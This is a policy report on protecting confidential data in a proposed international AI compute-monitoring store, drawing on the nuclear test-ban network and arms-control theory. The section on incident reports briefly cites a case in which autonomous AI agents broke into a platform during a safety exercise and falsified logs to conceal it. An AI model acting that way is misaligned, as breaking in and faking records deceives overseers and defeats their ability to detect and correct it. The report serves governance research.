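# Confidentiality and security of pooled international AI monitoring data

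## What would a shared AI monitoring system hold, and who would see it?

A shared AI monitoring system is a proposed international pool of records about the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Companies and governments would supply the records, and states in an AI agreement would use them to check that the others were complying. The pool, or monitoring store, might be kept in one place or consist of several linked national stores. An international staff, called the secretariat, would run it. As of December 2026, such a system exists only in research papers and policy briefs. The closest operating equivalent is a network of instruments that detects nuclear explosions.

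A monitor needs the store to support a compliance claim, which is a single statement such as "no undeclared training run exceeded the threshold". The same records will usually also let a reader work out other things, such as how many chips a company owns or when its next model is due. Collateral inference is learning something beyond the compliance claim from data supplied to support it. Most of the difficulty with a monitoring store comes from trying to support the claim without allowing collateral inference.

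### Training runs and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. A training run is one continuous process that sets or substantially changes those numbers by repeatedly passing data through the model on specialised chips. "Compute" means both this hardware and the amount of calculation done on it. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Such figures date quickly. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade.

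Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), roughly the size of the largest runs in 2025, would take a little under four months on 100,000 H100s working at half speed, and nearly 2,000 years on 16. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model quickly therefore needs a great many chips running at once, and a warehouse full of chips is much harder to hide than a dataset or an algorithm.

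That is the main reason proposals for monitoring start from compute. The Board adds that compute is easy to count and that few firms control it, with one company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argue that because chips are physical objects, a state can put checkable controls on them more easily than on data or code.

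### Three kinds of data

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would submit a training-run declaration to its own government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computers would check the declaration before granting access, and smaller runs would be exempt, at least at first. States would then know who was training frontier models and where.

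An inventory records how many AI chips are in use, where they are, how much computing power they have and how much electricity they draw. A usage report adds what the chips have been used for. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that national regulators collect usage reports from data centres, while an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, harmonises and monitors the national regimes. Proposals to halt frontier development altogether are stricter. One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts from the view that developers are not on track to make superintelligent systems safe in time. Under such a halt, members would move their AI chips into declared data centres, and no unmonitored site could hold more than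 the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices.

Inventories let a monitor check the declarations. Suppose a state reports 200,000 H100s running at half speed. In thirty days they can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the declared training runs account for 2 × 10²⁶, about 6 × 10²⁵ remain, enough for six undeclared runs at a threshold of 10²⁵. The remainder may be innocent, since the same chips also run models for customers. But only a usage report could show that, so the monitor tends to need more detailed records to settle each successive question.

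Incident reports, unlike the other material, arrive irregularly and describe something that went wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a 2026 case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. A useful report on such a case would explain how the agents got in and why nobody stopped them, which is information an attacker would also want. Some assessors want the duty to report to extend to near misses and the precursors of major risks, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks for this when it grades national arrangements.

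### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and prohibits all nuclear explosions. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory organisation, lists 187 signatory states. The treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. The organisation runs the monitoring provisionally, so this evidence comes from decades of practice, whereas the AI schemes above are proposals.

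The nuclear test ban treaty's International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete, and 293 stations were certified at the end of 2025. Seismic stations record tremors in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency waves in the air. Radionuclide stations collect the radioactive particles and gases that an explosion may release. The host state owns and operates each station, but the treaty organisation's Technical Secretariat has authority over the whole network.

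CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how the data is sent and processed. The main seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, and a further group sends records on request. Digital signatures and satellite timestamps show that nobody has altered the data on the way. Software in Vienna detects signals, groups those from the same event, and issues event lists one, four and six hours afterwards. Analysts then correct the lists and publish a reviewed bulletin within two days. The wind may take days or weeks to carry radioactive evidence to a station.

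Every signatory is entitled to all of this, including the raw recordings and the analysis. The treaty, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), obliges the Secretariat to give all member states "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything it stores. Governments log in through secure accounts, and many have set up national data centres to study the material themselves. The Secretariat in Vienna supplies software and training to states that lack them.

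The Secretariat's data centre scores each event against standard criteria and screens out those that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear causes. It does not announce that someone has tested a bomb, because the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states. A government that distrusts the data centre's analysis can repeat it from the recordings, which is a large part of why equal access makes the results more credible. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on coordinating solar geoengineering, notes that the network detected all six North Korean tests.

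The treaty also has confidentiality rules. The organisation may ask only for the information it needs, must use the least intrusive methods that are still effective, and must take every precaution to protect what it learns about civil and military activities and facilities. Member states must give special handling to whatever they receive in confidence, and may shield sensitive sites and data that have nothing to do with the treaty. All members have a right to see verification data, subject to the duty to protect it. Seismic data contains few secrets, so these rules matter little in daily data sharing. They would matter far more during on-site inspections, when foreign experts enter a state's territory, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and the organisation has so far held only field exercises. This makes the treaty an awkward precedent for AI, because a shared AI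 data store would rely most on the confidentiality rules, which have had the least practice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear test-ban network uses seismometers, which detect explosions in other countries whether or not those countries cooperate, and which record nothing about how the bomb works. *From Particles to Policy* describes the network as shared infrastructure that observes directly, rather than an audit layer on top of what states report about themselves. A shared store of AI monitoring data would be mostly an audit layer, because its records would come from company systems and, where armed forces or intelligence services use AI, from their systems too.

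Outsiders could instead watch from a distance, to some extent. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, heat signatures, electricity use, customs records and financial transactions as signs of a large data centre. These signs reveal that the data centre exists but are much weaker evidence of what its chips are doing, and a determined state could hide the building by putting it underground or next to a power plant. Harack and colleagues conclude that states do not have reliable detailed knowledge of one another's computing, and that monitoring has to rely mainly on cooperation. Tamper-detecting power meters inside data centres might be the closest thing to a seismometer for AI, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that they could not verify the computation itself.

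Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover even that. States then face a transparency-security trade-off, because monitoring detailed enough to show compliance may also reveal information an adversary can exploit. An inventory records basic facts such as the location and capacity of data centres, and the Board regards the problem as most acute where such facts could reveal something strategic.

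Equal access is the feature of the test-ban system that would be hardest to carry over to AI monitoring. Any member of the test-ban system can check the secretariat's work because any member can have the raw data. Sharing earthquake data this way does almost no harm, but the raw data in an AI store would itself be confidential. Giving every state access to it would expose a company's usage logs to its competitors' governments.

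### The parties

The companies that train AI models hold most of the information. They would like proof that their competitors obey the same limits, while keeping their own methods, schedules and security failures private. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to share information about a dangerous model with the authorities, "subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures" and to proprietary concerns. The assessment gave that promise half marks because so much of it was qualified by "may" and "aim to".

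Cloud providers rent computing capacity to developers and can see how much each customer uses and when, so they are well placed to check a developer's declaration. But customers pay them partly for discretion, and providers also have commercial reasons to conceal who their customers are and how much capacity is idle.

The home state, meaning the state with legal authority over a developer or data centre, wants to know what its own companies are doing, and a reporting duty would help with that. It also wants to see what other states have while hiding its own military and intelligence work and any weakness in its chip supply.

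Pooled monitoring data would give a rival state intelligence as well as reassurance. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand, after it released a model that almost matched the leading American ones. China's government has pushed back on the allegation. A verified inventory of chips might settle such a dispute, which gives the United States a reason to ask for one and China a reason to refuse, whether or not the allegation is true. Chinese planners would presumably study American inventories just as closely.

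Most other states train no frontier models. They want early warning and some assurance that the leading powers are keeping their commitments. They have less to hide, although a country that hosts foreign data centres may have customers to protect. The secretariat needs enough data to reach a finding that people believe, but it has good reason not to want more, since it would take the blame for a leak. Members of the public, including journalists and outside researchers, want to know whether the system works and whether an incident puts them in danger. They would also prefer to keep their personal data out of incident reports.

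### What exists in December 2026

Existing duties to report AI incidents are national or regional, and patchy. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act sets out serious-incident reporting by providers, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists a European Commission template for incidents with the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at frontier developers. Elsewhere the gaps are wide. Of the 105 records on serious-incident rules in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 78 confirm that no rule exists and only 27 contain a provision that requires or recommends reporting.

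The two leading powers, the United States and China, are no further along. Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has broad authority over its technology companies but divides oversight among several bodies. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports, but this channel would not pool data on training runs or chips.

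A common store would need more political will than either government has shown. President Trump declared at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Lee and Hedlin cite a Stanford count of 59 notable models released by American developers in 2025, so a store without those developers' records would be very incomplete.

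## What could a competitor or a rival state learn from the data?

A monitoring store could work without holding any AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use "confidentiality" mainly to mean protecting models, data and code from theft. A chip inventory or a training-run declaration contains none of those, but it describes how a company or a country uses its hardware. A competing developer would like to know when a rival's next model is coming and how cheaply the rival can train it. A planner in another state's defence or industry ministry would like to know how much computing power the country has, how quickly it could redirect that power in a crisis, and where the system would fail.

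In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, how the chips are connected, their utilisation and their network traffic. Daley warns that this data could also show how quickly a state can deploy computing power, what limits it, which sites serve the armed forces or intelligence services, and how a top laboratory runs its training.

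### Field by field

Nobody has actual leaks to study, but a capable analyst could draw conclusions like these from each field:

| Field | What a competitor could learn | What a military or industrial planner could learn | Available from outside in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count and type | How large a run the developer can afford; which suppliers it depends on | National capacity; whether export controls are working | Estimates for many large sites; analysts often infer the chip type |
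| Location | Local power costs and room to expand | Targets for sabotage or cyberattack; dependence on one power grid | Often for large sites, less often for small or hidden ones |
| Start and end dates | When to expect the next model, and whether to bring forward a launch | When capacity is tied up; how soon a new capability could arrive | Construction dates yes, training dates rarely |
| Total FLOP | How much the rival is investing in its next model | Whether the other side is pulling ahead | Rough estimates for some models, usually after release |
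| Utilisation | Engineering skill and the cost of a run | How much training a known stock of chips can deliver | Rarely; analysts assume a range |
| Outages | How often the hardware fails | Weak points in power or cooling; how long repairs take | Mostly no |
| Network layout | How the developer divides a model among its chips | Which failures would stop the most chips; whether separate sites can work as one | Mostly no |
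| Customer identity | Who rents from whom, and how much | Which commercial sites do national-security work | Partly; companies announce some deals and keep others secret |

The risk of disclosing a piece of data depends on who owns the chips. Harack and colleagues think businesses might tolerate disclosing exactly where their chips are. But armed forces that consider chips crucial to their strength would not want a foreign inspector to know where all of them are. Even in peacetime, knowing a location helps someone plan a cyberattack. Disclosure can also hurt a state by showing how little it has. Harack and colleagues give the example of an inspection that exposes a government's bluff about its power.

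Network data could also be useful to a competitor, though the reason is less obvious. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that this traffic follows patterns that depend on how the developer has split the work. The same patterns that could help a monitor recognise a training run could give a competitor clues to a method that helps the developer train faster.

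Fine-grained power readings could reveal when a project took place even if the declaration left out the dates. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a clamp-on probe to record the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 chip for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training from inference, which is the use of a finished model, and from work unrelated to AI, with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. Training is recognisable partly because each step ends with an update to the model's numbers, during which the chip draws noticeably less power. If the method also works on a whole cluster, which has not yet been shown, a power record could reveal the week in which a developer stopped training a model and began serving it to customers.

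### How a declared total reveals utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its chips' theoretical maximum that a training run actually achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so no large run comes close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that publishes data on AI computing, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical. The calculation is short:

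utilisation = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds)

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips could perform at most about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer declares a total of 1.56 × 10²⁶, it achieved 40 per cent of that maximum.

A competitor can compare that percentage with its own and estimate how much money it would save by closing any gap. The run took 108 million chip-hours, which would cost about $160 million to $320 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumes in its work on training costs. A competitor that achieves only 30 per cent would need 144 million chip-hours for the same run and would pay between $54 million and $108 million more.

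The figure is useful to a planner because it applies to more than one site. Anyone who knows that a developer gets 40 per cent of peak performance from its chips can look at its next data centre and estimate what it could train there. Analysts already attempt this in public with poorer information. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses leaked remarks and supply-chain data to judge what the Chinese developer DeepSeek could do with its reported computing power. It also examines whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could plausibly have trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it claimed.

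An outsider with only the declared total and the dates would still need the chip count, and counts made from outside are rough. Epoch AI, which measures data centres from a distance, reports in its *Methodology* that its estimates of the power available to a site's computers fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Analysts often have to derive the number of chips from that power. An error of that size would put the chip count in the example anywhere between 36,000 and 70,000 and the utilisation between 29 and 56 per cent, which the competitor could have guessed from the typical range.

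Uncertainty about the number format and the kind of training also protects the developer. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8 bits. If the peak speed in the example is for 16-bit numbers but the developer used 8-bit ones, the ceiling doubles and the utilisation falls to 20 per cent. For models trained on Nvidia's H800 chips, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for initial training on a large body of data, but only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. A low figure may therefore mean poor engineering or a lot of reinforcement learning. A competitor who knew how good the engineering was could use the figure to learn about the training method.

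The declared total therefore reveals much less by itself than alongside an exact chip count, and a monitoring store would probably hold both. The count is already public for a few sites. For example, the data-centre company Crusoe published information on the number of chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

A rival could estimate the chip count even if the declaration left it out. Someone who knows the total computation, the dates and the peak speed of each chip, and assumes a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, can work out that the developer used between 40,000 and 67,000 chips.

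The store also needs to include utilisation, because checking declared runs against an inventory depends on it. At full speed, the 50,000 chips could have performed another 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so a monitor cannot rule out a second, hidden run unless it can tell whether 40 per cent utilisation was reasonable. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation among the unsolved research problems in verification. Utilisation is commercially sensitive, but it is also part of the evidence for the compliance claim, so removing irrelevant data would not remove it.

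### What a series of reports adds

Collateral inference becomes easier as reports accumulate. Daley gives the example of attestations, which are signed statements from hardware about what it is or what it has run. Even if each one is harmless alone, a sequence of them may show the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Suppose a cluster issues one attestation for every completed job. If it issued 60 in March, 55 in April, four in May and then none until September, that would suggest the researchers had finished experimenting and started one long run. After two or three such cycles, a competitor could make a fair guess at the date of the next model.

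Similarly, a year of outage reports may show how reliable a country's computing base is, though a single outage reveals little. Daley adds that a rival could compare the reports with power consumption, satellite images, recruitment, scientific publications and movements of equipment. A company that contributes to a published total could also subtract its own figures to learn the combined figure for everyone else.

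Stored data is a longer-lasting problem because the tools for analysing it improve. Daley argues that a state has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might extract from the archive, as well as what analysts can extract now. The state cannot take back data that a rival has already copied, so it may be accepting a risk it cannot estimate.

How much a competitor or rival state could gain from the data depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, today's record cluster would have about one thirty-fifth of the record capacity in three years, and few people would be interested in its old chip count. Information about the address of a military data centre or a weak point in a region's power supply would stay valuable much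 longer.

Little measurement supports Daley's argument. Daley cites research that measured leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but accepts that it does not settle what a hostile state could extract from a whole monitoring system. The possible leakage still gives states a reason to hold data back, and Daley expects them to do so.

### What outsiders already know

A report does no harm if its readers already have the information. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspection involves no trade-off between transparency and security if a rival's own intelligence gathering has already revealed everything the inspection might expose by accident.

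Much information about large data centres is already public. Epoch AI's analysts find sites through news reports and company announcements, then buy satellite images and study the cooling equipment to estimate power use, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Applications for air-quality permits often list the backup generators, and sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name.

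Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of 13 American sites in November 2025. The database covered 86 sites by September 2026, and by 6 November Epoch AI estimated that it accounted for 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent.

The method also works on sites in China, so a planner in Washington can learn about them without any treaty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. It names the probable chip models and projects growth to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the site now has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

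Companies' own statements provide more information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* uses OpenAI's reports to trace the growth of its computing fleet from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Competitors can also pay for better data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a private model of data-centre activity for forecasting and business intelligence. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites and other sources, so they presumably know more.

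The gaps are large, however. Epoch AI warns that it may overlook sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. A site with the 50,000 chips in the earlier example would probably be one of these, since that many H100s and their servers draw roughly 70 megawatts. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Misidentifying the type of cooling can also ruin an estimate, as when the analysts first calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin.

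National totals for computing power are even less reliable where chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an April 2026 estimate of the computing power smuggled to China, and the high end of the range is more than five times the low end.

Satellite images do not show when a training run started, how many operations it took or who paid for it. Analysts try to estimate training compute after a model is released, but Epoch AI says that companies sometimes disclose too little for a precise estimate.

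Cloud providers have much of this missing information. Heim and colleagues found from provider documents and six interviews that providers already record who their customers are, which hardware they rent and for how long. Providers also track power use and network traffic between machines, and some track how hard each chip is working. They do not normally inspect a customer's code, data or training settings, but Heim and colleagues argue that the existing records would probably be enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its total compute.

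The evidence that software can recognise AI runs is encouraging but thin. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software distinguished between AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and Heim and colleagues concede that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Harack and colleagues cite the same study to argue that classifying workloads reliably is very difficult without declarations, even when nobody is hiding anything.

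Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that American providers report high-risk customers to the American government. They argue that this need not reduce privacy, because the provider already knows how much computing each customer uses. The argument is much weaker for an international store. A customer gives its provider these details under a contract, in return for a service, and has no such arrangement with a foreign ministry. Pooling the records would let new parties read them, even if it created no new data.

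Competitors may already be in a position to see some of this data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google is one of Anthropic's cloud partners and also trains competing models, so Anthropic has to rely on contracts and Google's internal controls to keep its usage records from the people who would benefit from them.

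How much harm a leak adds depends on the site as well as the type of data. For a large civilian data centre that analysts have already studied, the declared location adds almost nothing, and an exact chip count replaces an estimate that was probably fairly close. For a small or military cluster, both could be new to a rival. Training dates, utilisation, outages and customers' shares would be new almost everywhere. States would therefore reveal the least by sharing an inventory of large civilian sites, and the most by sharing the usage records that would help to rule out an undeclared run.

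## When does fear of exposure stop states from sharing?

Arms control negotiators faced the transparency-security trade-off long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this trade-off mathematically and argue that it explains why states so seldom agree to limit weapons, even when a limit would save both sides money. The same reasoning applies to any agreement that one side could break by building something in secret.

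### The two requirements

State B could arm, and state A wants to stop it. They bargain over something worth 1 in each period, such as territory or influence. If A fears that B is arming, it can attack, impose sanctions or build up its own forces, all of which harm both sides. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers better terms in return.

The deal has to give A a good enough chance of catching B if B cheats (the transparency requirement). It also has to ensure that what A learns by watching B doesn't make A so strong that it would rather fight or race than honor the deal (the security requirement).

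Sometimes A's own spies and satellites are good enough. Leaving off some subscripts, Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal without inspections (their Proposition 2) is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(Wₙ − V) − k

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, and is less than 1.
- λ is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A notices an attempt without B's help.
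- S is the surplus, meaning the value that a deal adds to what the two sides would get without one.
- Wₙ is what B can expect once it has its new arms.
- V is what B gets if the deal collapses.
- k is the cost to B of one attempt.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, which is the surplus multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. This happens if the attempt succeeds and everyone can see the new arms, or if it fails and A notices.

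Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, which makes the whole dispute worth 10 over time. B would get 4 without a deal and 8 with new arms, and an attempt to arm costs 0.1 and works one time in ten. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 4) − 0.1, or 0.26. If A would otherwise tolerate the arming, the surplus is the arming costs that the deal saves, about 0.53. The left side then reaches 0.26 only if τ is about 0.5, so A needs roughly an even chance of noticing an attempt in any one period.

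If A's own intelligence falls short of that, B can let in inspectors. The first condition stays much the same, with a higher chance of detection in place of τ and with penalties adjusted for what A has learned. But Proposition 3 adds a second condition, which is the security requirement:

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λWₙ + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here Wₒ is what A could get from a war or an arms race while B is open to inspection. The left side adds up what A could get by exploiting its access and what B could get by throwing the inspectors out and arming. The right side is the total value to be divided. If the left side is larger, no division will satisfy both states. With the invented numbers, Wₒ can be no higher than about 5.7. If conflict was worth 5 to A before the inspections, the deal could still hold if that value rose to 5.5, but not if it rose to 6.

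No level of monitoring works when the least access that would deter B from cheating is more than B can safely give, because A would take advantage of it.

Coe and Vaynman find that if openness did not make B less secure, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because B could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile. In an appendix, they also prove that without a deal B stays closed even when everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would still weaken it in a conflict. A refusal to share data is therefore poor evidence of cheating.

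The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a few would not change the result, but that many would make a deal harder to sustain because A would sometimes punish a state that had complied. This matters for AI because software that classifies computing work still makes mistakes.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing largely on the work of Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own survival. The United States was covertly helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

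The inspectors also needed access to places on which Saddam's safety depended. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both guarding him and concealing the weapons programmes. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Many senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

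The recordings are good evidence that the fear was real. It is much harder to support the further claim that, without this fear, Iraq would have opened up fully and there would have been no war in 2003. That claim assumes Washington would have accepted a clean inspection result and kept inspectors in Iraq permanently.

Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the hulls. Limits on aircraft and armies were harder to check, because a factory making civilian planes could soon switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked those limits, and the Allies had already made inspection work in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to be inspected. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while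 other countries did not know. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Cold War negotiators got round this problem by limiting what inspectors could see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and easy to hide from satellites. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. By 1987 Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and the two sides signed a treaty that allowed much narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor checked whether each missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

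Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending this problem caused. They chose the settings themselves, and there are competing explanations. For instance, they credit satellites for the success of the American-Soviet missile talks of the early 1970s, but by then long-range missiles had also become easier to tell apart from civilian space rockets.

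### Where AI data centres fit

Daley also cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), who sort military technologies by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that closer look reveals more secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

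Plants that make nuclear fuel are hard to tell from plants that make bomb material, but they do little else, so states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. In biotechnology, however, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting the factory around it could expose many trade secrets. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing verification system, although Daley points out that ordinary politics also played a part.

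An AI data centre is easy to recognise, but its use is hard to determine because the same cluster may run a chatbot in the morning and analyse intelligence in the afternoon. On integration, it scores worse than a nuclear plant and about as badly as biotechnology. This puts it close to the scheme's worst combination, uses that are hard to tell apart and high integration, for which almost no arms control agreements exist.

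However, negotiators can choose which distinction a treaty requires the monitor to draw. If every training run above a threshold must be declared, whether civilian or military, the monitor needs to know only how large a run was. Integration would still be a problem, because the records that show a run's size come from machines that also do secret work. A state could move its secret work to separate buildings that are exempt from monitoring, but then it could hide a training run there.

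### The stations that went silent

The test-ban network shows how quickly a state's attitude to sharing can change. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, released radioactive material. American officials suspected that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had blown up.

The monitoring stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna on 10 August, and others followed on 13 August. Most reports counted four silent stations, but Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, counts five of Russia's seven radionuclide stations. According to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), the two that kept sending were not near the path of the radioactive cloud. The Defence Ministry, which had carried out the missile test, also ran the stations.

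Russia first blamed communication and network problems. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov then said that sending the data was "entirely voluntary". A spokesperson for the test-ban organisation agreed that sharing was not binding, partly because the treaty is not in force (Finnegan, 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*).

Outsiders suspected a deliberate shutdown. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, cites a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another. This does not rule out a single fault in a shared network, but such a fault would have had to leave the two stations away from the cloud unaffected. Pollack suggests that Russia wanted either to avoid embarrassment or to protect the design of the engine. The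 mix of radioactive isotopes in the air can reveal what kind of device released them, and perhaps something of its design.

TASS reported that two stations were back online by 20 August and were sending the data they had failed to send earlier. Dubna and Kirov were still not transmitting the next day. Nobody has proved a motive. If the shutdown was deliberate, it fits the model well, because Russia shared its radionuclide data while the readings revealed nothing important and stopped when they might have described a new weapon. An AI monitoring store would also depend on feeds that the host country could switch off. Sending the data later can fill gaps in the record, but too late to give other states the warning they wanted.

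### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that in AI these problems would make one another worse. A state that fears collateral inference restricts its data, which leaves the other side less sure that the state is complying. Better analytical software restores some of that certainty, but it can also make agreement harder, because it extracts more secrets from the data the state still shares and so makes the state warier. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which would expose even more.

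Daley illustrates the politics with the 1963 test-ban negotiation, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and neither was based on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

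Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The parties should be able to use technical and institutional means to separate the compliance claim from the secrets around it, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. This goes further than a promise by inspectors to ignore what they do not need. He wants the technical body to test what information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other sources.

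The idea builds on demonstrable control, a term Vaynman uses in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). A host can decide where a human inspector goes, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or remembering what they see. With a camera, the host can fix the direction and resolution. The monitoring state may still have to explain how its equipment works, which could reveal its own secrets, so older and familiar technology is often more reassuring.

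The 1987 missile sensor was filterable in Daley's sense, and it helped to break a similar deadlock. Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could do the same for AI computing against a hostile state. Filtering also cannot help when the evidence is itself the secret. A list of military data centres, for example, identifies potential targets however carefully the monitor handles it.

### Which AI data would pass?

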